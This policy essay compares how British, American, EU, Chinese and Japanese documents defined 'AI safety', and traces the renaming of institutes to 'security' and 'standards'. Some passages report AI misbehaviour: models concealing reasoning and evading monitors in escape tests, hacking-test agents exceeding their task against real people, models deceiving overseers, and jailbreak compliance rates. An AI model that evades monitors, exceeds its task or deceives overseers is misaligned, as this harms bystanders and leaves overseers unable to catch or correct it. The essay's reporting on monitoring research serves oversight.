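The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which British officials had defined separately in 2023. A writer using *anquan* has to add a qualifier to distinguish them. The word appears in the Chinese title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later. Someone reading only the English title could easily assume that "safety" means what it did at Bletchley.

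The framework came from TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes guidance on testing generative AI that the committee had published earlier in 2024. Companies must test for risks that would be familiar in most countries, such as ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, as well as risks specific to China, including content that incites people to "overthrow the socialist system".

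In the guidance, TC260 also told companies to "pay close attention" to long-term risks such as AI that deceives people, models that copy themselves and biological weapons. These closely match the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul a few months later. TC260 required companies to test for discrimination and forbidden political content, but it required no specific measures against the kinds of risk discussed at Bletchley. The British institute, by contrast, tested regularly for dangerous capabilities and rarely for bias.

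### The EU's short list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest of these texts to Bletchley. It helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it have to prove their compliance in other ways, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* predicted would be more burdensome.

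The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. It specifies four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Manipulation is the main addition to the Bletchley agenda. The list does not include discrimination, but companies must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. Transparency and copyright have their own chapters.

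The code's short list leaves out biased hiring software, but the AI Act covers it elsewhere, classing it as high-risk because of what employers use it for, whatever the size of the model. European lawmakers could therefore keep "safety and security" narrow in the code. British officials had also kept bias off the Bletchley agenda, but British law on it was much weaker.

### Similar institutes, different meanings

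*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an October 2024 paper by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, grouped the UK, US and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". It described each as a technical government body with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All three put evaluations at the centre of their work.

Bodies elsewhere differed more. The EU's AI Office evaluates models and also regulates AI across the European market. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing centre for research on digital trust. France's centre put more weight on innovation. Canada had announced an institute but published little about it.

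Even the three first-wave institutes did different jobs. The UK institute had about £100 million and was the only one to have published substantial test results. The US institute had $10 million for 2024–25 and the most detailed plans. The Japanese institute planned to use other countries' evaluations rather than do its own research and development.

The comparison is convincing on how the institutes worked but less informative about what each meant by safety. Araujo and colleagues reported a complaint that the institutes might neglect fairness and bias. It fits the British and American test results much better than it fits the guide Japan had published only a few weeks earlier. Japan modelled its institute on the British one but did not adopt the same priorities.

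### How far Bletchley's scope spread

Bletchley's two priorities, biological weapons and loss of control, spread to the Seoul statement, the Chinese guidance and the EU code. The Seoul statement is weak evidence of wider agreement, since the UK co-hosted the summit and many of the same governments took part. The Chinese and European texts are stronger evidence because China and the EU were writing rules for their own companies and had no need to follow a British agenda.

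Bletchley also left bias, misinformation and similar harms to other forums, but this did not become standard. Japan's institute included fairness in its definition of AI safety, and TC260 required tests for discrimination. The EU came closest to the British approach, but only in one chapter of a code that sits under a much broader law. Governments agreed far more easily on a few dangers that "safety" should cover than on what it should exclude.

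Zhipu had to work with two of these definitions of AI safety. It promised at the Seoul summit to set thresholds for severe risks, and under TC260's guidance in China, it also had to test its chatbots for ethnic discrimination and political dissent.

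## Why did the UK and US drop the word "safety" in 2025?

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and the US renamed its own in June. British ministers said they wanted a clearer focus on national security and crime. The US commerce secretary said he wanted to stop regulation from holding back American companies, although the US institute had never regulated any companies.

The UK and US changed their institutes' mandates more than the tests the institutes were already publishing, which mostly concerned misuse and changed little. The UK ruled out a focus on bias. The US dropped harms to individual rights from its institute's mandate and gave the renamed body new work on Chinese AI and foreign regulation.

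### The Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the third summit in the Bletchley series, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was called the AI Action Summit, and safety was only a small part of the agenda.

The summit's closing statement, reproduced by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The word "safe" appears in a list of adjectives that includes "open" and "ethical". One paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments. The only specific danger it mentions is the risk to "information integrity".

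The statement doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. At Seoul, ministers had aimed to prepare proposals for severe-risk thresholds by the French summit, but the Paris statement contains none. It has much more on the subjects that critics of Bletchley had wanted to discuss. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

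Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The UK and the US refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025). A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. By that account, the UK thought the text was too weak on the dangers it had put first at Bletchley.

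US Vice President JD Vance had nearly the opposite complaint. He told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* (2025), and added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and helping workers.

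Vance objected to "safety" as a reason for caution about American technology, but he took threats from foreign AI seriously. In a passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and promised to block them. The Commerce Department made much the same distinction when it rewrote the US institute's mandate four months later.

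*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation. "Resets" was an exaggeration, because many governments still signed the statement. But the UK and the US, two of the countries that had done most to build the Bletchley agenda, did not sign, for different reasons.

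### From safety to security in the UK

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would focus on. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children.

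The same press release states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle explained the decision in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He thought the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He also pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He wrote that bias still mattered, but that other parts of his department were dealing with it. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy).

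British officials had made a similar argument before Bletchley, when they left bias to other forums. The argument was somewhat stronger this time because Kyle could point to specific programmes he controlled. However, he did not suggest that either programme would test new models before release, which the institute did. A competition to make hospital software fairer is useful, but a company won't learn from it that its next chatbot gives poorer teenagers worse career advice.

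The press release was also misleading about what the institute would keep doing. All its examples involved people misusing AI, and it did not mention loss of control, although Kyle's letter did. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore this.

"Security" had also changed meaning, from protecting AI systems in the founding paper to mainly protecting the public from AI. All the dangers he gave as examples were safety problems under the 2023 definitions.

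Ministers presented the new name as a change of focus that would not affect the institute's work. Kyle said in the press release that the work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) added that the name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. That fits most of the tests the institute had published, but not its founding paper, which also included plans to test for societal harms such as bias.

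Critics disliked the loss of that wider plan. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He agreed with acting on national security and crime, but thought the UK still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the change as a hint that the UK would follow the US in putting innovation ahead of regulation.

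### From safety to standards in the US

The American change took longer. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order makes it US policy to keep and strengthen the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, the economy and human flourishing. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

The order doesn't mention the AI Safety Institute. But many of the institute's first tasks had come from Biden's order, and Trump's advisers were now reviewing those tasks, so the institute's future was unclear for more than four months.

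The new order also used "bias" in a different sense. Biden had usually meant discrimination against people because of race, sex or similar traits. Trump wanted AI systems to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This concerns the political slant of a model's answers, so a hiring tool that rejects women could still pass a test for it.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the US AI Safety Institute's research consortium a revised cooperation agreement. The previous version had asked for expertise in AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. The new one mentioned none of these and asked partners to prioritise reducing ideological bias. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, both of which had been safety tasks in Biden's order. The agreement governed work with outside scientists, so it is only indirect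 evidence of what the institute's own staff were testing.

#### The June mandate

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations" had too long been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

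The statement gave the centre these tasks:

- develop guidelines for making AI systems more secure, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- reach voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks;
- assess American and foreign AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence in adversaries' AI;
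- work on testing methods with other agencies, including the defence and energy departments;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The centre's national security tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Much of this was familiar, since the institute had tested models for help with biology and hacking in 2024. The word "demonstrable" was new, and it probably discouraged work on mainly theoretical dangers. Lutnick's list didn't include models' ability to act on their own, which Biden had told the institute to test in his national security memorandum, though the words "such as" allowed for risks not on the list.

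The mandate no longer included harms to individual rights or the memorandum's instruction to consider discrimination and privacy where appropriate. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the rebranding a major change that put more emphasis on the potential of commercial AI, but reported that the centre would still evaluate safety. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a move from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to free companies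 from national security standards and to hold their systems to those standards.

#### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, Trump's advisers published *America's AI Action Plan*, which confirmed the centre's role in testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also gave the centre a more political job, which was to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results as appropriate (quoted in Khanna, 2026).

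Under the plan, NIST would remove references to misinformation from its voluntary risk framework, but testing a Chinese chatbot for propaganda is surely testing for misinformation. In effect, the administration still treated misinformation from a foreign rival as a harm.

The plan was more open to research on loss of control than Lutnick's statement had been. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and called for a research programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, would lead it with the centre's help.

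America's AI Action Plan was at least as concerned about slow adoption by American organisations. It attributed this to distrust, complicated rules and a lack of clear standards, and proposed places where companies could try AI tools under lighter rules. NIST later described a consortium focused on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The consortium that supported the US institute in 2024 had been set up for safety. Good measurements could serve either purpose, since a hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic tool if it can check how often the tool is wrong.

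### What left, what stayed and what arrived

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes what members do together without stating a purpose, which probably made it easier for governments with different priorities to stay in the network.

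| Body | What left | What stayed | What arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | Bias | Weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards, loss of control | Fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime as priorities |
| US institute | Harms to individual rights, including discrimination and privacy | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Foreign AI systems, international competition, foreign regulation, adoption |
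| International network | "Safety" as its stated purpose | Joint work on testing methods | A name based on measurement |

The table shows changes in each body's official purpose. These don't always match changes in its work, so people have explained the new names as a real narrowing of the work, a more accurate label for work that was already narrow, or a political signal.

### Was the British change real?

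For the UK, the "accurate label" explanation fits the test results best. The institute's main published work on bias, the career-advice experiment, was a year old when the name changed, and the test results the institute published in May 2024 did not cover bias. Kyle's announcement therefore did not end any large bias-testing programme that the institute had made public.

But the old mandate would have let the institute start testing new models for discrimination. After February 2025, a researcher who wanted to do that would have had to argue against a public statement by the government. The change narrowed what the institute could do, though it mostly removed work that it might have done later.

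The reference to freedom of speech looks more like a political signal. The founding paper did not list freedom of speech as a subject, and the institute had already dropped disinformation campaigns from its priorities for misuse, so Kyle had little work to rule out. On the same day, at the same conference, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech. Kyle's officials must have prepared the announcement before that speech, so it was hardly a reply, but they may have wanted to reassure Washington that the institute would not police political opinions.

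British politics offers another possible motive. The UK announced the change alongside a new agreement with Anthropic, under a headline about unleashing growth. Ministers argued that controlling serious risks would increase public confidence in AI and lead more people to use it. "Security" suited that argument better than "safety", which Vance had just associated with timidity. Ministers may well have been sincere about security too, since the UK had already given it as a reason for refusing to sign in Paris.

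#### Loss of control under the name "security"

The institute's later work counts strongly against the idea that it would study only criminals and hostile states. Its own description of its research, on the AI Security Institute website, gives seven examples:

- cyber misuse;
- safeguards;
- alignment, or how reliably AI systems behave as intended;
- control, or how to oversee systems that may be misaligned;
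- autonomy, including whether systems can copy themselves or evade control;
- human influence, or how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy;
- societal resilience.

Three of the seven are about AI systems that might not do what people want. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff to pursue them.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published one of its clearest warnings about loss of control, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have another AI model review its actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything dangerous. This works only if the actions or reasoning show signs of danger. The paper reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals. When researchers told models to escape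 from weak simulated environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had been testing models before release to track the properties that make oversight possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, their paper behind that post, concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The findings show that one of the main methods for catching a misbehaving agent is becoming less dependable. They don't show that AI agents are already beyond control, since the escapes took place in simulations and the agents were told to attempt them.

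In August 2026 the institute also reported a failure of its own. AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that researchers had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker, and that a small number of runs went wrong. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, redesigned the tests and begun to monitor them as they ran, and it could resume most of them.

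The incident is hard to classify as purely a safety or a security matter. The institute was studying a security threat, AI-assisted hacking, when the agents caused an unintended problem. Under the 2023 definition, this was a safety failure. In their December post, the institute's researchers wrote that oversight was critical for "AI safety", so staff were still using the old phrase.

#### Some societal harms, but not bias

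The renamed institute also continued some of its research on society. In a study in *Science*, which the AI Security Institute features on its home page, researchers tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people to measure how well chatbots could change political opinions. Techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This research is close to what the founding paper had planned under "manipulation and persuasion", and it is relevant to elections.

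The research on human influence and societal resilience continues the work on psychological effects and the grants for systemic safety that the institute began in 2024. Neither bias nor privacy appears among its seven examples. The institute kept the societal harms that ministers could most easily describe as threats to the country, such as mass persuasion, and left out discrimination. The persuasion work might have continued whatever the institute was called, because it had hired specialists in persuasion before its name changed. Chris Summerfield, who came to lead its research on societal impacts, is now one of its research directors.

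In October 2026 the AI Security Institute took on a further role. The prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI, and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute would help. The institute argued that AI had outpaced several ways of managing its risks, and that these risks were now emerging while companies were still developing their models. It wanted developers to agree on better practices, but it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

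### Was the American change real?

The case that dropping the word was political signalling is stronger for the US than for the UK. Lutnick promised to free innovators from standards, but the institute's standards were voluntary, so his promise makes more sense as a message to companies and voters about the previous administration.

The institute's duties changed along with the message. It was now meant to protect American companies from foreign rules, a diplomatic and commercial task unlike anything in its 2024 vision. That task can conflict with testing, because a body that promotes American AI abroad has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that make it.

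In September 2025, NIST published the centre's first major evaluation of foreign AI, which combined the old and new mandates. It compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The jailbreak test resembled the institute's work on Claude in 2024. The propaganda test was new, as were the comparisons of price and performance, which are more relevant to competition than to danger.

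For work on discrimination, the US change was probably a greater loss than the British one. The US institute had published no tests for discrimination, so Lutnick did not stop any visible programme, but he dropped Biden's instruction to consider it in testing. That instruction was only three months old when Trump took office.

### The American centre in 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

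This second name change appears to have barely changed the mandate, whereas the 2025 change came with new tasks. The opening of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre still works on serious misuse. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July it and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Khanna, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. NIST has asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much AI helps people do something. Another guide covers how companies should prepare for incidents while training and testing models, which is closer to accidents and loss of control than anything in Lutnick's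 list of examples.

The centre's independence is now a bigger concern than its name. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 about the centre's unstable leadership. The administration had removed one director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

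Khanna also asked why the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models. Propaganda was one of the few harms that the Trump administration had added to the centre's mandate, and the Action Plan had given the centre the new task of testing for it barely a year earlier.

By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national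 cyber director.

Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more.

In September 2026, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading American companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were complying.

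## Which harms were in and which were out, document by document?

Ten test cases make the documents easier to compare. All the documents treat three of them as safety problems: help with a biological weapon, an AI-assisted cyberattack, and a model that deceives the people overseeing it. No document treats a self-driving car crash or an autonomous weapon as a safety problem. The other five cases each count as a safety problem in at least one document but not all: a biased hiring tool, fraud with a cloned voice, election disinformation, mass job loss, and the energy used to train models.

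### How the marks work

Whether a case is marked in or out can depend on its details. Here the hiring tool and the car both run on narrow AI. A company trained the hiring tool only on records of past applicants, and the tool rejects qualified women although nobody wanted it to. The autonomous weapon belongs to a country's army, which uses it to find and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

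"Safety" means the document covers the harm as a safety problem. "Elsewhere" means the document acknowledges the harm but puts it under another heading or leaves it to another document or forum. "Excluded" means the document names the harm, or the type of system that causes it, and rules it out. A question mark means another reader could reasonably choose a different mark.

The marks are based on the most specific passage about the harm or the system. A broad definition is not enough to earn a "Safety" mark, because the British definition of 2023 would cover nearly every case and hide the differences.

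The US institute had no founding paper as detailed as the British one, so its column draws on the strategic vision that NIST released in May 2024, the draft guidance on misuse, the published tests and the institute's work with other countries that year. The last column covers the International AI Safety Report.

| Case | Summit introduction | Declaration | Executive order | UK institute (2023) | US institute (2024) | Report (January 2025) |
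| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a biological weapon | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Model that deceives its overseers | Safety? | Safety? | Safety | Safety | Safety? | Safety |
| Biased hiring tool | Elsewhere | Elsewhere? | Elsewhere | Safety? | Elsewhere? | Excluded |
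| Fraud with a cloned voice | Not mentioned? | Elsewhere? | Elsewhere? | Safety? | Safety? | Safety |
| Election disinformation | Elsewhere | Safety? | Safety? | Safety | Not mentioned? | Safety |
| Self-driving car crash | Not mentioned | Not mentioned? | Elsewhere? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Mass job loss | Elsewhere | Not mentioned? | Elsewhere | Elsewhere? | Not mentioned | Safety? |
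| Autonomous weapon | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Elsewhere | Not mentioned | Not mentioned? | Excluded |
| Energy use of training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Safety? |

The report has the most "Safety" marks, with seven, followed by the UK institute with six. The declaration, the order and the US institute have four each, and the summit introduction has three. The order touches on nine of the ten cases, but puts most of them under headings such as civil rights and consumer protection.

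The International AI Safety Report is also the only document with harms marked "Excluded", because it states the limits of its scope and gives examples. Not mentioning a harm has much the same effect on what a document covers, but the omission is harder to dispute.

These totals depend on which cases are chosen. Including copyright and privacy would have added two more "Safety" marks to the report's column, and including credit scoring and medical diagnosis by narrow AI would have added two more exclusions.

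### Where the marks are arguable

Twenty-one of the 60 marks have a question mark, and five of those are for fraud with a cloned voice. The International AI Safety Report has the only clear mark for this harm because it lists "financial fraud through voice impersonation" as a malicious use. In the summit introduction, the UK government described misuse as a "bad actor" getting help from AI, which fits a fraudster. But the government's examples were biological attacks, cyberattacks, dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems, all much more serious than a phone scam.

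The executive order deals with the fraud case in two sections. Labelling and detecting fake audio is one of the safety tasks in section 4. Fraud itself comes under consumer protection in section 8, where Biden encouraged regulators to protect the public from it and to combat robocalls that AI makes worse.

Each of the other marks for fraud is based on only a few words. The Bletchley Declaration mentions AI's potential to "generate deceptive content" in the same paragraph as fairness and privacy. The UK institute planned to test whether models could aid "cyber-criminality", a term that may not cover telephone scams. The US institute has a mark because the international network that the United States chaired gave fraud and impersonation as examples in its research agenda on synthetic content.

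Election disinformation is the only case that counts as safety in the declaration but not in the summit introduction, although both come from the same summit. British officials had left misinformation to other forums, but the governments then listed disinformation in the declaration's paragraph on frontier risks as something that AI "may amplify". Counting it as safety in the declaration is arguable because the governments dealt with deceptive content separately in the previous paragraph.

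Neither the summit documents nor the executive order mentions elections. Biden called disinformation a societal harm, and the most relevant task he set was again to label synthetic content. The UK institute came closer by listing effects on democracy, and the International AI Safety Report describes attempts to "affect political outcomes". The US institute's work on synthetic content could help counter fake campaign videos, but its 2024 publications did not present elections as a subject.

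The summit introduction gives "mass automation" its own glossary entry but leaves the problem of mass job loss to others. The declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas where people already use AI, and it acknowledges "significant risks" in those areas without naming unemployment. The same list includes transport, so the declaration's mark for the car crash is doubtful for the same reason. The UK institute's founding paper raises the labour market only in the minister's foreword.

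The label "elsewhere" describes a document's text, and people could still discuss the harm. In the chair's statement on the summit, the UK government reported "substantive discussion" of AI's effects on wider society.

#### The car and the power station

The car crash row is probably the most surprising, because no column marks it "Safety". A car that kills a pedestrian is a safety problem in the ordinary sense of the word and under NIST's definition. British officials mentioned transport only as something that AI could make "safer and cleaner".

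Biden's executive order came closest to treating transport harms as a safety issue. It asked transport advisory committees for advice on "the safe and responsible use of AI" within 90 days and told a research agency to look into self-driving vehicles. But it put these tasks in the section on protecting consumers, patients, passengers and students, so they could be marked "Safety" based on the wording or "Elsewhere" based on the section heading.

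The International AI Safety Report generally excludes car crashes, but it counts some robotics and navigation models as general-purpose AI. If a carmaker used one of the most capable of these models to drive a car, a crash could fall under the report's chapter on reliability.

The energy row shows that a document can discuss energy without naming AI's electricity use as a harm. The declaration lists clean energy among the things AI could help with. In her foreword, Donelan looks forward to "near-limitless clean energy". Biden gave the Department of Energy 180 days to report on how AI could improve the electricity grid. He also told companies to report the location and computing power of their largest clusters, but not how much electricity they used.

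Only the International AI Safety Report covers the energy that Aitself consumes. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and found no clear sign that the growth in energy use was slowing. Energy use and job loss both have question marks in the report's column because its glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and a model with harmless outputs can still use a lot of electricity or displace workers.

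### The hiring tool: outside because of the system or because of the harm

The biased hiring tool is marked "Elsewhere" or "Excluded" five times, for different reasons. The reasons are easier to tell apart if we suppose the company replaces its narrow tool with one built on a leading chatbot's model, and the new tool rejects the same women.

| Document | Narrow hiring tool | Tool built on a leading general-purpose model |
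| --- | --- | --- |
| Summit introduction | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| Declaration | Elsewhere? | Elsewhere? |
| Executive order | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| UK institute (2023) | Safety? | Safety |
| US institute (2024) | Elsewhere? | Elsewhere? |
| Report (January 2025) | Excluded | Safety |

Changing the model brings the tool within the report's scope. The report devotes a chapter to discrimination and excludes the original tool only because it is narrow.

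Both the new tool and the original one were outside the Bletchley summit's agenda. Officials wrote that bias could come from AI "both at the frontier and not", and they left all of it to other forums. They had also ruled out low-risk narrow systems, so removing only one of these limits would not have brought the original tool onto the agenda.

People who wanted these documents to cover more could object to the choice of systems or to the choice of harms. In July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the choice of systems, calling "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that excluded existing models from governance, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. If British officials had accepted his objection and included every AI model, they could still have left bias to the OECD. Similarly, someone could have argued for covering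 narrow tools in the report without arguing about bias.

On hiring, the executive order covers the widest range of systems. Biden asked for guidance on "AI and other technology-based hiring systems", so even a simple program that nobody would call AI could qualify. He treated hiring discrimination as a civil rights matter, and the type of software can't have been his reason for keeping it out of the safety section.

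The UK government's founding paper for its AI safety institute lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for testing, so the harm is clearly in. The institute's mark still depends on a judgement about whether the narrow tool has the "high potential for harm" that the institute required of narrow systems. That condition doesn't apply if the tool runs on a leading general-purpose model.

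It is unclear whether the US institute and the declaration count bias as a safety harm. The institute's vision includes harm to individual rights in safety, but its draft guidance refers developers elsewhere for help with bias. The declaration lists bias and safety as separate items. Its clause on "relevant specific narrow AI" might cover the original tool.

### The weapon: missing from every safety agenda

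The table has two rows about weapons. Every document treats the danger of a model helping someone make a biological weapon as a safety problem, but none treats an army's use of weapons that contain AI as one.

Much of the difference comes from who does the harm. The documents mostly describe misuse as the work of criminals, terrorists and other outsiders. British officials wanted the summit to combat misuse "by non-state actors", and Biden's interim reporting rule used the same phrase for biological weapons. An army that attacks its intended targets with its government's authorisation isn't misusing its weapon in this sense, and the weapon hasn't malfunctioned or escaped control.

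The British definition of safety covers accidental harm of any kind, which includes a weapon mistaking a bus for a tank. But none of the British documents applies the definition to military systems. The UK institute planned to work with the "defence and national security community" as a source of expertise on the risks of advanced AI. The founding paper does not suggest that the institute would examine the armed forces' own systems.

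The executive order removes military AI at several points, as its text in the Federal Register makes clear:

- Biden asked for a separate memorandum on AI that the military and intelligence agencies use.
- NIST's guidelines for red-teaming did not have to cover AI that forms part of a national security system.
- The rules for AI in federal agencies did not apply to such systems either.
- American diplomats were to seek international agreement and technical standards "outside of military and intelligence areas".

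The mark is "Elsewhere" and not "Excluded" because Biden left the subject to another document instead of dropping it. The US institute is harder to mark. The taskforce it set up in November 2024 covered "conventional military capabilities", which might include autonomous weapons. But the taskforce was meant to test models for national security risks, so it was probably more interested in what an adversary could do with a commercial model than in how the Pentagon used its own weapons.

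The International AI Safety Report excludes autonomous weapons on the grounds that they use narrow AI, but this explanation is incomplete. An army could build a targeting system on a leading general-purpose model. That system would meet the report's definition of general-purpose AI but still have no obvious place among the 13 risk chapters, so the report would be leaving it out because of the type of harm it causes.

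"AI safety" in these documents covers a person who asks a chatbot about nerve agents, but not AI weapons built by governments. There are reasonable arguments for dealing with these weapons separately. Armies work under different laws from companies and keep much of their technology secret. A summit that included the United States, China and Ukraine would probably have found it very hard to agree on a text about military AI.

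### The deceptive model: present everywhere, in different words

All six columns have a "Safety" mark for a model that deceives its overseers, but three of those marks are inferences. The summit introduction refers only to systems that people would want to align with their "values and intentions". The declaration refers to unintended problems of control. A model that lies to its testers isn't behaving as they intend, so it fits both descriptions. The only deception the declaration mentions is deceptive content, which is a different problem.

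Biden's executive order mentioned deception in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, but not in the list of test results that companies had to report until NIST wrote its guidelines. The closest item on that list was a model's ability to copy or spread itself, so a company that caught its model deceiving testers might not have had to report it before the guidelines were written.

The UK institute went further and planned to measure models' ability to deceive human operators. The US institute's mark, the weakest in the row, is based on its vision document's mention of interpretability, which could help researchers detect a deceptive model, and on the White House's request for tests of malicious behaviour. Neither the institute's guidance nor its published tests covered deception.

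The report also describes how models might mislead people without any plan to escape their control. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who cannot spot a mistake in a difficult answer may reward the model for sounding right. The report cites recent evidence suggesting that this could teach models to make their errors harder to see. It treats escape as a hypothetical future danger, but this problem could arise with the training methods that developers were already using.

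One reason the documents agree on deception is that no established regulator was responsible for models that deceive their makers, whereas officials could refer bias to civil rights agencies and job loss to labour ministries. This doesn't explain why the documents also agree on biological weapons and cyberattacks, since governments already had agencies and treaties that dealt with both.

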